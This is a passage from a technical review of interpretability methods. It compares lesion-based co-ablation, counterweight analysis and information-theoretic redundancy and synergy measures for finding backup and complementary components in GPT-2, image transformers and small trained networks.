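A language model outputs a logit, or raw score, for every word in its vocabulary. Gong and colleagues define the size of an effect as the variance of the logit changes, weighting each word by its probability in the intact model, and average this over prompts. An effect that adds the same amount to every logit therefore has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

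The eight-component example has a single output, so we can square the change in that output. Let T be the primary set and D an automatic standby. Lesioning D changes the output by 0 in the intact network and by 3 once T is gone, so D's co-ablation score is 9 − 0 = 9. Lesioning C changes the output by 4 in both states, so C scores 16 − 16 = 0. With S2 as the primary set, S1's effect falls from 3 to 0, so S1 scores 0 − 9 = −9. J computed from squared damage gave the unrelated pair C and T a value of +24. Co-ablation avoids this error because it subtracts the right reference output before squaring.

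With R1 as the primary set, R2 also gets a score of 9. Co-ablation therefore detects active partners and automatic standbys but doesn't distinguish between them. It gives a manual standby a score of zero, the same as N.

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are impossible to find without removing the primary set. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal. Let b be a backup and n an irrelevant component, both with an activity of 1 in the intact network, and let

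output = q + (1 − q)·b

While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b does, so lesioning b does no damage, and the gradient for b is 1 − q = 0. Component b and the irrelevant component n both have an activity of 1, a gradient of 0 and a damage of 0, so any score calculated from these three quantities is the same for both. Once the primary set is removed, the output equals b, so lesioning b removes the whole output, while lesioning n still changes nothing.

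The formula multiplies out to q + b − q·b, which is also the formula for "R1 or R2". The backup in the proof is dormant in the sense that losing it has no effect, but it may still be active. The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time. It doesn't rule out finding b from its weights, or from how closely its activity follows the primary set's.

A second result explains what the comparison measures. If the primary set has two members, p1 and p2, then

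change in u's effect = J(u, p1) + J(u, p2) + three-way interaction of u, p1 and p2

Larger primary sets add more terms in the same way. If any one of R1, R2 and R3 is enough, J is zero for every pair, but the three-way interaction is +3. Removing R1 and R2 together therefore shows that R3 can take over, which pair lesions in the intact network would miss.

The terms can also cancel. If any two of three components are enough to perform the function, u has a J of +3 with each of the others and a three-way interaction of −6, so the total is 0. Removing the other two destroys the function, and u alone cannot preserve it. Removing only one of them would show that u can act as a backup. The result of a co-ablation search can therefore depend on how much of the circuit the experimenter removes first.

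### The backup heads in GPT-2

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the name task in the smallest GPT-2. The three main name movers were the primary set, and eight of the other 141 attention heads counted as true backups.

Those eight labels come from the lesions that researchers used to map the circuit, not from construction, so the test measures agreement with an earlier lesion study.

The intact model favours the right name by 2.57 logits. Lesioning the three name movers lowers this margin by 0.28, and lesioning the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Lesioning all eleven lowers it by 1.30, which is more than the sum of the separate drops, so J between the two groups is +0.72.

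| Score | AUROC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Single-lesion damage in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching with layer blocking, intact model | 0.665 |
| Lesion effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Measuring heads only after removing the name movers mixes new backups with heads that were already important. Most of the gain comes from subtracting each head's effect in the intact model. The same subtraction works with gradients and raises the AUROC of attribution patching with layer blocking to 0.938.

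Co-ablation's lead over single lesions depends partly on the replacement value. The lesion scores in the table come from replacing a head's output with zero. When Gong and colleagues used the head's average output instead, the single-lesion damage score rose to 0.753 and the co-ablation score to 0.974. Co-ablation was still far ahead, but its lead fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

The ranking is less accurate at the top than the AUROC suggests. Four of the eight backups are among the first eight heads, and about six are among the first 20. Average precision is 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best score computed from the intact network. True backups make up 5.7% of the candidates.

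Gong and colleagues tested whether removing any three heads would have worked as well by searching 5,000 random sets of three. They kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to task performance and in how far they moved the output. When they used these wrong sets as the primary set, the AUROC averaged 0.40 on new prompts. Removing heads that pass information to the name movers gave 0.69, so a wrong set from the same circuit can still recover part of the answer.

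The origin of the labels matters because a score modelled on the original analysis outperforms even co-ablation, reaching 0.971. This score measures the change in a head's direct contribution after the name movers are removed. To reduce the circularity, Gong and colleagues built a second set of labels without removing anything. They selected heads that attend to the right name and whose weights copy names, then kept the five with weak contributions. Three of these were among the original eight. On this set, co-ablation reached 0.983, while single-lesion damage scored 0.444, partly because the selection favoured heads that do little in the intact model.

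Measures that compare heads with one another also predict the original labels well in the intact model. A measure of how closely a head's output follows that of the name movers has an AUROC of 0.93, and a measure of how strongly the head attends to the right name has an AUROC of 0.96. The blind spot in the proof is real, but an experimenter who knows what the primary heads attend to can often get around it.

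Holding the backups' outputs fixed shows whether they respond when another component is removed. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the eight known backups at their intact outputs, and the margin fell by another 0.57. Holding the eight heads ranked highest by co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, and holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. So at least part of the takeover is automatic. But this test does not identify the known backups, because holding the eight heads ranked highest by attribution patching, none of which was a known backup, lowered the margin by 1.36.

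Gong and colleagues also used the ranking to complete a circuit. They replaced every GPT-2 head outside the circuit with its average output, then measured how much the margin changed when they removed the name movers. A circuit's incompleteness is the difference between this change and the change from removing the name movers in the full model.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without the backups | 0.474 |
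| With eight random heads added | 0.499 |
| With the known backups | 0.300 |
| With co-ablation's top eight | 0.236 |
| With the eight largest effects after removing the name movers | 0.181 |

The set in the last row has the lowest incompleteness but contains only one of the known backups. When Gong and colleagues removed this set together with the name movers, the output was about as far from the result of removing the known backups (a KL divergence of 0.46) as when they removed random heads instead (0.47). The divergence for co-ablation's set was 0.17. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the model's response using the wrong components.

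The only test with roles fixed by construction simulated component effects rather than using a working network. It included 100 backups, whose effect grew from about 0.04 to 0.42 when the primary set was removed, and 100 inert units, whose effect did not grow. Co-ablation had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.42 and 0.51 for the intact-network scores. Because the growth was built in, this result mainly shows how much noise co-ablation can tolerate. With more noise, its AUROC fell to 0.63.

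The evidence from other circuits and models is weaker. In twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2, the score's rank correlation with how much of the repair each head did averaged only 0.12, though it was positive in eleven. On eight other models, co-ablation always found a more damaging set of additional heads than random selection did. But attribution patching with layer blocking, which does not remove the primary set first, did slightly better when averaged over model families.

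### Functional substitutability

A manual standby requires a substitution. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* tests a limited form of it on attention heads in the same layer. The experimenters remove head i, multiply the output of head j by a factor α, and choose the α that brings the network's output closest to the original:

substitutability of i by j = 1 − (change that remains with the best α) ÷ (change from removing i)

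A value of 1 means that j fully makes up for the loss, and 0 means that it doesn't help. The paper calls this conditional functional substitutability because the value is calculated separately for each input. The value is undefined when removing i does no damage, so this measure cannot be applied to R1 or R2.

In the eight-component example, C is a perfect substitute for T by this definition. Removing T lowers the score by 3 points, and multiplying C by 1.75 raises its contribution from 4 to 7, which restores the score to 13. This result is absurd because the example has only one output number, so any component that raises it can stand in for any other. In a real classifier with many outputs, C would have to change all of them the way T did. D would get 0 as a substitute for T, because a silent component's output is zero and multiplying it by any number gives zero. The measure therefore detects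 active components that could do more, but misses idle ones like D.

The experimenter also chooses the factor α for each input by comparing the result with the intact output, which a damaged network wouldn't have. In an image transformer, the best substitute with the best α recovered 0.37 of the damage on average. Substitutes chosen at random, by similarity or by gradient-based importance recovered 0.20 to 0.26 when α was chosen the same way, so more than half of the recovery required no search for a good functional match. The best substitute without rescaling recovered 0.12.

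The usual measures are poor predictors of which substitute will work. Substitutability is only weakly related to gradient-based importance, and practically unrelated to the similarity of the heads' weights, outputs or attention patterns. Two heads can have similar outputs but different effects later in the network, or the reverse.

The best substitute for a head also depends on the image. Each head had five candidates, and over 32 images the most frequent best candidate ranked first 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 29 per cent if the best were picked at random for each image. The ranking was still partly consistent for a given image, because the same candidate stayed best 83 per cent of the time after a slight change of colour and 50 per cent after a mirror flip. But a list of substitutes made from one set of images would be of little use for another.

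Good pairwise substitutes also don't guarantee that several heads can be removed at once, because two of the removed heads may rely on the same substitute. The paper therefore tested every way of keeping six of the 12 heads in the last layer of an image transformer. Keeping the best six gave a KL divergence from the full model of 0.013, compared with 0.051 for keeping the six with the highest gradient-based scores.

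### Counterweights and lesion strength

The eight backup heads account for only about half of the apparent repair in GPT-2 after the name movers are removed. According to Gong and colleagues, the name movers directly contribute 2.52 logits to the margin. Without them, the contribution of the backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. The other 133 heads change more in total, from −0.77 to +0.39, and much of the apparent repair comes from heads that had been pushing against the right name.

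Wang and colleagues, who mapped the name circuit, found that some heads opposing the right name did so less strongly after the name movers were knocked out. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described compensation between the layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to neurons that normally oppose an earlier head and oppose it less once it is removed. They attributed another part to normalisation, which rescales the total signal and so can strengthen the remaining components when one is removed. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

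Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is one mechanism after all, and that it operates before any lesion. Suppose T contributes 5 points, and a component K always subtracts 40 per cent of whatever T contributes. Together they add 5 − 2 = 3 points. Lesioning T removes its 5 points but lowers the score by only 3, because K no longer subtracts 2. K appears to have compensated for the loss, but it has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

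| Measurement | Automatic standby D | Counterweight K |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the intact network | 0 | −2 |
| Contribution without T | +3 | 0 |
| Score after lesioning this component alone | 13 | 15 |
| Co-ablation score with T as the primary set | +9 | −4 |

Lesioning K alone in the intact network distinguishes it from D, because the score rises. Conditional co-ablation also distinguishes them, since K's effect shrinks when T is removed, while D's grows. Holding each component at its intact output does not. With K held at −2, lesioning T lowers the score to 8 instead of 10, so K also appears to contribute to the repair. J doesn't distinguish them either, because it is positive for both pairs.

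The second part of the argument is that setting a neuron to zero can be a much stronger intervention than removing its information, and that the strength and direction of this lesion vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. Ahmad and colleagues place every intervention on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal activity, 0 is the midpoint (here 4) and −1 is its activity on the opposite statement. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one, so the lesion makes the signal four times as strong in both cases but reverses it only on the true statement.

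Ahmad and colleagues used this scale on four language models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers changed these neurons step by step and measured the contributions of 81 later components, which they had selected because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. They fitted a straight line for each component:

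contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 components. It was negative for 52 of them (the counterweights) and positive for the other 16. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at doses of ½ and −½.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but not that it is exactly linear. A curve predicted the response at intermediate doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. The measurements are also averages over hundreds of prompts, so the response could look gradual even if a standby switched on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt.

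A negative slope also does not show that a component opposed the answer in the intact network. Suppose D supplied exactly what was missing, so that its contribution was 3·(1 − T). This is also a straight line with a negative slope, but D contributes nothing while T works and never opposes the answer. The backup heads in GPT-2 are closer to this case than to K, because their direct contribution is positive before the lesion and grows after it.

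Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2's name circuit by swapping the signal of two name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the word the model is about to predict. The other six heads, most of them backup heads, had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. One known backup, head 10.6, did not respond measurably. Its contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues had left the third intact.

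Both groups found that the response grows gradually. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the output of the backup heads grew by 4, 8, 11 and 15 per cent, with no sign of a threshold at which dormant heads become active. Normalisation explains only a minor part of the response in both studies. It accounts for at most 4.5 per cent in the components that Ahmad and colleagues audited, and the backups in GPT-2 kept about 80 per cent of their growth when Gong and colleagues prevented the rescaling.

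Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured released opposition and other responses separately, using the same name task. They added up the direct contribution lost with the lesioned heads, then worked out which changes elsewhere had offset it. In GPT-2 XL, lesioning ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32, the response of all other components for 0.51, and normalisation for most of the rest. The balance was very different in three sizes of Pythia:

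| Model | Direct contribution lost | Released suppression | Response of other heads | Neuron layers and normalisation | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

A negative fall means that the margin grew. Released suppression accounted for most of the repair in the smallest model and none in the 1-billion model. However, the two responses can replace each other. In the 1-billion model, holding the main responding head at its intact output reduced the margin by only 0.10. Holding the suppressing heads as well reduced it by another 0.94, which cancelled the repair completely. The suppressing heads may therefore suppress less when the main responding head cannot respond, as a standby would.

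Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues makes a single mechanism less likely. They removed the lesioned heads' signal only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as they had after a full lesion, but the backup heads hardly responded. The backup heads seem to react to wider changes in the network rather than directly to the missing signal.

Other components do offset part of the loss, as the original finding said. Some of this repair occurs because components that had been counteracting the removed one no longer have anything to counteract. The rest comes mostly from heads that were already contributing a little and now contribute more. These newer results count against the idea that backup components sit idle until another is removed. Ahmad and colleagues have shown that the first kind of repair is common among the components they selected, but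 not that it explains every case.

The amount of repair also depends on the model. About two thirds of the lost contribution reached the output in the largest Pythia, and none did in the smallest. In image transformers, substitutability increased with size. The average recovery by the best substitute rose from 0.34 in the smallest model to 0.60 in the largest, partly because the larger models have more heads to choose from. Although these are different kinds of models, the two trends are compatible, because a component that could compensate if an experimenter amplified it will not necessarily do so when another one fails.

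## Do information measures of redundancy and synergy agree with lesions?

Lesions and substitutions change the network, but information measures need only recordings of the intact one. Researchers can use these recordings to calculate whether two components carry the same information about an output, or carry some of it only in combination. If the results matched those of lesions, researchers could find redundant and complementary pairs from recordings alone.

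### Mutual information and its parts

Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss with a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Suppose X1 and X2 are copies of the same fair bit, and the output Y equals that bit. Each copy alone gives 1 bit of information about Y, and both together still give 1 bit, so the information is redundant.

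Now suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and Y is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Given either input alone, Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input alone gives 0 bits of information about Y. Both together determine Y and give 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

Most cases are mixtures. In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced partial information decomposition (PID), which splits the total into redundancy R, synergy S, and the unique information U1 and U2 that only one of the inputs provides:

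I(X1; Y) = R + U1

I(X2; Y) = R + U2

I(X1, X2; Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

These are three equations with four unknowns, so they have no single solution until one of the parts is defined. Williams and Beer defined redundancy by taking, for each value of Y, the smaller of the amounts that X1 and X2 reveal about that value, then averaging over the values. Others have since proposed different definitions, and researchers have not generally agreed on which is best.

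### AND and OR

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits again, and let Y be X1 AND X2. Y is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If X1 is 0, Y is 0. If X1 is 1, Y equals X2 and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so X1 provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about Y, and so does X2.

The two inputs are interchangeable, so they give equal amounts of information, and taking the smaller amount makes no difference. Redundancy is therefore 0.311 bits, unique information is 0, and synergy is the remaining 0.5 bits.

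"X1 or X2" gives exactly the same numbers as the AND gate, because swapping 0 and 1 in the inputs and the output turns one gate into the other, and mutual information depends only on the probabilities of the states, not on their labels. Any other definition of redundancy that ignores labels would also give the two gates identical profiles.

Lesions affect 0s and 1s differently. Damage here is the share of cases in which a lesion changes the output. In the AND gate, setting either input to 0 alone changes the output only if both inputs were 1, which is a quarter of cases. Setting both to 0 changes the output in the same quarter, so J = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. In the OR gate, setting one input to 0 changes the output only if that input was 1 and the other was 0, which is a quarter of cases. But setting both to 0 changes the output in three quarters of cases, so J = 3/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = +1/4.

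| Gate | Redundancy | Synergy | J, inputs set to 0 | J, inputs set to 1 | J, inputs replaced by coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.5 | −1/4 | +1/4 | −1/8 |
| OR | 0.311 | 0.5 | +1/4 | −1/4 | −1/8 |

Setting the inputs to 1 instead of 0 reverses both signs. Replacing them with fresh coin tosses, which favour neither value, removes the difference between AND and OR. So the disagreement comes from the replacement value, which the information profile does not include.

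The two approaches agree exactly if damage means lost information. Deleting X1 loses U1 + S, deleting X2 loses U2 + S, and deleting both loses everything. Subtracting the single losses from the joint loss leaves

J = R − S

This is +1 for the copied bit, −1 for XOR and −0.189 for both AND and OR. It assumes an ideal reader that makes the best possible use of the information left after a lesion.

### Identical recordings from different networks

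A real network's later layers are not an ideal reader. Suppose X1 and X2 are again copies of one bit, and three networks use them in different ways:

| What the network outputs | Damage from setting X1 to 0 | From setting X2 to 0 | From setting both to 0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X1 or X2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

When intact, the three networks have the same activity and the same output on every input, so no calculation from recordings of X1, X2 and Y can identify which network they came from. The redundancy is 1 bit in all three, but the two components are a redundant pair only in the network that outputs "X1 or X2".

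Information measures also need activity that varies. In the eight-component example, every working component always has the value 1, so its entropy and its mutual information with the score are both zero, and C would look no more important than N.

### Networks trained on logic gates

Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, trained small networks on two gates that need different kinds of information. COPY outputs the first of two input bits, while XOR needs both. Each network had two hidden layers of ten neurons, and they trained ten networks for each setting.

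They calculated a synergy score for each neuron from the activity of the trained network:

1. Sort each neuron's activity into three ranges.
2. For each pair of neurons in a layer, calculate the information they jointly provide about the state of the next layer, and subtract what the more informative of the two provides alone.
3. Average the results over all the pairs that include the neuron.

They then switched neurons off one after another in each layer, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. Performance fell faster when the most synergistic neurons were switched off first, especially in the XOR networks.

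Proca and colleagues trained networks with dropout rates of 0, 10, 30 and 50 per cent. Dropout silences random neurons during training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. Higher rates increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both gates. With dropout, COPY networks kept performing well until more than half of their neurons were removed, even when the most synergistic were removed first. XOR networks were still sensitive to losing their synergistic neurons.

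The researchers knew what each gate requires, but not what each neuron did, because training determined the neurons' roles. The experiment therefore shows that the synergy score is related to damage, but not that neurons with high scores form complementary pairs. To establish that, the researchers would have had to measure J.

The score could also be related to damage simply because the trained networks contained many silent neurons. A neuron that is always silent has zero synergy with every partner, and switching it off does nothing, so such neurons would correctly rank among the least important. But a neuron that determines the state of the next layer by itself also has zero synergy with every partner, because no partner can add any information. The score would rank this neuron among the least important too, even though removing it would break a network that relied on it.

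### Mutual information of single neurons

Ranking neurons individually by how much information each one carries about the correct label takes less computation than measuring combinations. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested this ranking on networks trained to classify digits, clothing and photographs. When they ranked all the neurons of a digit network together and removed the least informative first, the network performed worse than when they removed neurons at random.

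The ranking failed because it compared neurons in different layers. Neurons in the first layer detected general features, and each carried little information about the label, but the second layer depended on them. Removing the least informative neurons therefore mostly removed neurons from the first layer. Within a single layer, the ranking usually worked in networks with the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs. The results were less clear for another activation function and for networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activity.

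Amjad and colleagues also describe two cases where the ranking must fail even within a layer. If two neurons have identical, informative outputs, both get a high score, although the network could do without one of them if its weights were adjusted. If the label is the XOR of two neurons' outputs, both neurons get a score of zero, although together they determine the label.

In a large layer of one of the photograph networks, about 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full performance, but about 250 had to be removed before the network could no longer classify. Because of this redundancy, a list of sufficient neurons would be much shorter than a list of those whose removal destroys the function.

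### O-information for groups of neurons

PID becomes impractical for large groups, because the number of parts grows faster than exponentially with the number of components. O-information summarises the balance in a group of n variables with one number:

Ω = (n − 2)·H(all) + Σ [H(variable j) − H(all except j)]

Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For two components and an output, it equals R − S, which is +1 for the copied bit, −1 for XOR and −0.189 for both AND and OR. Like the full decomposition, Ω therefore can't distinguish AND from OR.

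Larger groups add another difficulty, because O-information does not single out one variable as the output. Suppose three neurons copy the same random bit and the label is independent of it. Including the label, the group has four variables, a total entropy of 2 bits, and an Ω of +1. Ω is positive because the neurons are redundant with one another, even though they carry no information about the label.

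In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) applied O-information to 20 digit classifiers, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. They tried every group of six neurons in a layer, then enlarged the best group one neuron at a time. Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last.

That appears to contradict Amjad and colleagues, who inferred from their lesions that deeper layers are more redundant. But Clauw and colleagues compared the most redundant and most synergistic groups they could find, while Amjad and colleagues tested how many neurons a layer could lose. A layer can contain a strongly synergistic group and still have many neurons it can lose.

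Clauw and colleagues tested whether the synergistic neurons were important by resetting them to their initial weights, freezing the others and retraining the network. Accuracy dropped less than when they did the same with neurons chosen at random or by mutual information. The researchers preferred retraining because a lesion puts the network in states that did not occur in training. But the chosen neurons can acquire new roles during retraining, so the result is evidence that they can learn the task and not that the original network depended on them.

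### A vulnerability score

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, propose a measure that is closer to a lesion. For each neuron, they calculate the share of the layer's information about the label that would be lost without it:

vulnerability of neuron i = I(Xi; Y | all other neurons) ÷ I(all neurons; Y)

Vulnerability doesn't depend on any definition of redundancy, and the number of calculations grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Each of two copies of a bit has a vulnerability of 0, each XOR input has 1, and each AND or OR input has 0.5 ÷ 0.811 = 0.62. The equal scores for AND and OR are correct predictions of single lesions, since setting one input to 0 makes either gate's output wrong for a quarter of input patterns, but setting both inputs to 0 damages the two gates by different amounts.

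The researchers point out that a neuron can have high synergy with its partners even when losing it would not matter, because other neurons carry the same information. Suppose the XOR of X1 and X2 gives the label, and X3 carries a copy of the label. X1 then has an average pairwise synergy of 0.5 bits but a vulnerability of 0. This may be a weakness of the score Proca and colleagues used.

Gutknecht and colleagues tested vulnerability against lesions by training ten digit classifiers, each with three layers of five neurons, and setting the neurons to zero one at a time. Across all 150 neurons, vulnerability had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the loss of accuracy. Within the three layers, the correlations were 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83. Weight size, activation statistics and a gradient-based score mostly did not predict the damage consistently, and most of their correlations were not significant.

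Dropout, which here silenced one random neuron of a layer at each training step, again made the networks more robust. The layer's vulnerability fell to about a hundredth of its former value. Lesioning one of its neurons lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 per cent in the standard networks.

Gutknecht and colleagues prove that vulnerability sets a lower limit on the damage, since no later layer can restore lost information. It doesn't set an upper limit. In the network that outputs "X1 and X2" from two copies of a bit, both copies have a vulnerability of 0, but losing either one makes half of the outputs wrong because the network doesn't correctly use the information still in the other copy.

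The good results also come from unusually narrow layers. In the same paper, a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces had layers with up to 2,048 activations, and vulnerability was practically zero in every layer, so it couldn't rank the components. Like single lesions, vulnerability also fails to identify redundant and complementary pairs.

Averaging over a layer hides even more. If a layer contains one XOR pair and one pair of copies, and each pair carries a different bit of the output, the average measures of redundancy and vulnerability both equal 1, just as they do for a layer in which each piece of information is in exactly one neuron.

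### Relevance and overlap in image networks

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, distinguish how much information a channel carries about the task from whether other channels in the same layer could supply what it provides. A single importance score mixes these two properties. They measured both in three image classifiers, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

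Task relevance is the estimated mutual information between the channel's average activity and the margin by which the network favours the correct class. Peer overlap is the estimated mutual information between the channel and each other channel in its layer, averaged over those channels. Both estimates use the same formula, where ρ is the correlation between the two quantities:

information = −½ · ln(1 − ρ²)

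A third measure, input capture, estimates how much of the variation in the layer's input the channel picks up. Safaai and colleagues expect a channel with high input capture and low peer overlap to be hard to replace.

In the trained networks, the average rank correlation between input capture and task relevance was 0.012. Peer overlap was also nearly unrelated to relevance. Its correlation was about 0.05 with a measure that ranks almost exactly as relevance does. The correlation between input capture and relevance fell during training. It was about 0.7 in ResNet-18 and VGG-16 before training, and after ten passes through the data it was 0.39 in ResNet-18 and 0.05 in VGG-16. ResNet-18 finished these runs at 0.22, so input capture and relevance did not become fully unrelated in every analysis.

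A near-zero correlation can also result from poor measurement. When the researchers estimated task relevance with a method that does not assume bell-shaped distributions, the new ranking of channels had a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.10 with the old one. So even if relevance and overlap are different properties, it is unclear which channels are most relevant. Input capture has a different problem, because it can change when a channel's weights are rescaled, even if the next step undoes the rescaling and the network's output stays the same.

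### When redundancy means relevance

The measure that reproduces the relevance ranking is a popular version of PID redundancy, called minimum mutual information:

R = the smaller of I(X1; Y) and I(X2; Y)

Safaai and colleagues state as a lemma that this quantity depends only on how informative each channel is on its own, not on the correlation between them. In their networks, the resulting redundancy score correlated with task relevance at 0.990.

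For example, let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let the output consist of both. Each input provides 1 bit about the output, so the formula gives a redundancy of 1 bit. This is misleading because the inputs share no information, and losing either one loses half of the output. Williams and Beer's original definition also gives 1 bit.

This affects the dropout result from the logic-gate networks, because Proca and colleagues used minimum mutual information for their main analysis and the original definition as a check. An increase in either measure does not necessarily mean that the neurons came to carry the same information. The better evidence for real redundancy is that the networks survived more lesions.

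The score still correlated with task relevance (0.81 to 0.88) when redundancy was redefined to account for the joint behaviour of the channels. Its relation to peer overlap is unclear because the paper gives correlations for the same two networks of about −0.2 in the main text and about +0.35 in an appendix.

### Lesions and peer replacement

Safaai and colleagues lesioned 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining. Low input capture predicted low damage only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.125. Adding a measure of whether a few peers could account for the channel's activity raised the correlation to 0.171. In a larger analysis, they compared pairs of channels with equal input capture, and removing the channel with more peer overlap did less damage in 55.3 per cent of pairs. With so many channels, this is clearly not chance, but using overlap to choose which of two channels to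 remove would be only slightly more accurate than tossing a coin.

A more informative experiment tested whether the other channels still carried the missing information. The researchers trained a linear formula to reconstruct each channel from its eight most useful peers, then substituted the reconstruction for the channel. Among channels whose removal did noticeable damage, the substitution helped in 84.3 per cent of cases and undid a median of 68.7 per cent of the damage.

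An ideal reader could have recovered much of the lost information from the peers, but the network's later layers had no means of extracting it, so the lesion did damage. As with the manual standby D, the experimenter had to build a replacement, but here it combined parts of eight working channels. Lesions and information measures can therefore both be right about such a channel, because the network in its current form needs it even though most of what it provides is available elsewhere.

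Reconstruction quality was a better predictor than task relevance of how much damage the replacement would undo, with rank correlations of 0.423 and 0.225 respectively. Among channels of similar relevance, the correlation was 0.218 for reconstruction quality and almost zero for relevance and input capture. This is good evidence that relevance and replaceability are different, but the comparison favours reconstruction quality because the replacement was the reconstruction itself.

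### Pruning

The researchers also removed 10 to 95 per cent of the channels according to various scores, retrained each network briefly and measured its accuracy. The numbers below summarise how much accuracy the networks kept as computation fell, so higher is better.

| Network | Best score based on input capture or overlap | Best score based on relevance | Weight magnitude | Gradient times activation |
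|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.774 | 0.694 | 0.454 | 0.402 |
| VGG-16 | 0.611 | 0.543 | 0.706 | 0.600 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.564 | 0.464 | 0.420 | 0.442 |

Scores based on input capture or overlap beat those based on relevance in all three networks and in all 11 other combinations of network and dataset. But in VGG-16, plain weight magnitude was better than both.

Random removal is harder to beat than the table suggests. In a separate comparison over a slightly different range, it scored 0.523 in VGG-16, above the best score based on input capture or overlap (0.483). In ResNet-18 it scored 0.614, just above the best relevance score (0.606) and far above weight magnitude (0.393). Random removal did clearly worse than both families only in MobileNetV2.

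A likely reason is that each score used one threshold for the whole network. If a score tends to be lower in some layers, the threshold can nearly empty them, while random removal takes a similar share from every layer. Amjad and colleagues had warned against comparing information scores between layers for this reason. The best method in ResNet-18 also used gradients to decide how much to remove from different parts of the network, so its lead over relevance was not due to input capture and overlap alone. A simpler score without this step reached 0.713, only 0.019 above relevance.

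Newer architectures gave mixed results. In ConvNeXt-T, an image network, the correlation between input capture and relevance was higher, at 0.154, but pruning by input capture or overlap still beat pruning by relevance in all three runs. In a vision transformer, the correlation averaged 0.010 but ranged from −0.23 to +0.38 across the 12 blocks, so the two properties can be clearly related in individual blocks even when the average is near zero.

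## How do input-attribution methods fare on networks wired by hand?

Many attribution methods score a network's inputs, such as pixels, words or table columns, rather than its internal components. Inputs can have the same roles as components. For example, two symptoms may each be enough for a diagnosis, like R1 and R2, or count only in combination, like S1 and S2. To check input scores, researchers again need a network whose designer chose what each input does.

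### Why known data are not enough

Zhang and colleagues showed with a tiny example that a network can ignore an input that the data make relevant. One training image contained a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The other contained a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. A trained network classified both images correctly. It also did so when it saw only the edge objects, but when it saw only the central objects, its accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing. (The central objects may still have had some influence, because accuracy changes only when the network's answer changes.)

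In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, to recognise shapes and dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often with every background, about 95 per cent of the attribution fell on the object. When some objects appeared more often with particular backgrounds, only about half fell on the object, because the network had learned to use the background. For a vision transformer trained on the balanced images, the share was about 70 per cent, and nobody can tell how much of the shortfall is due to the methods and how much to the network.

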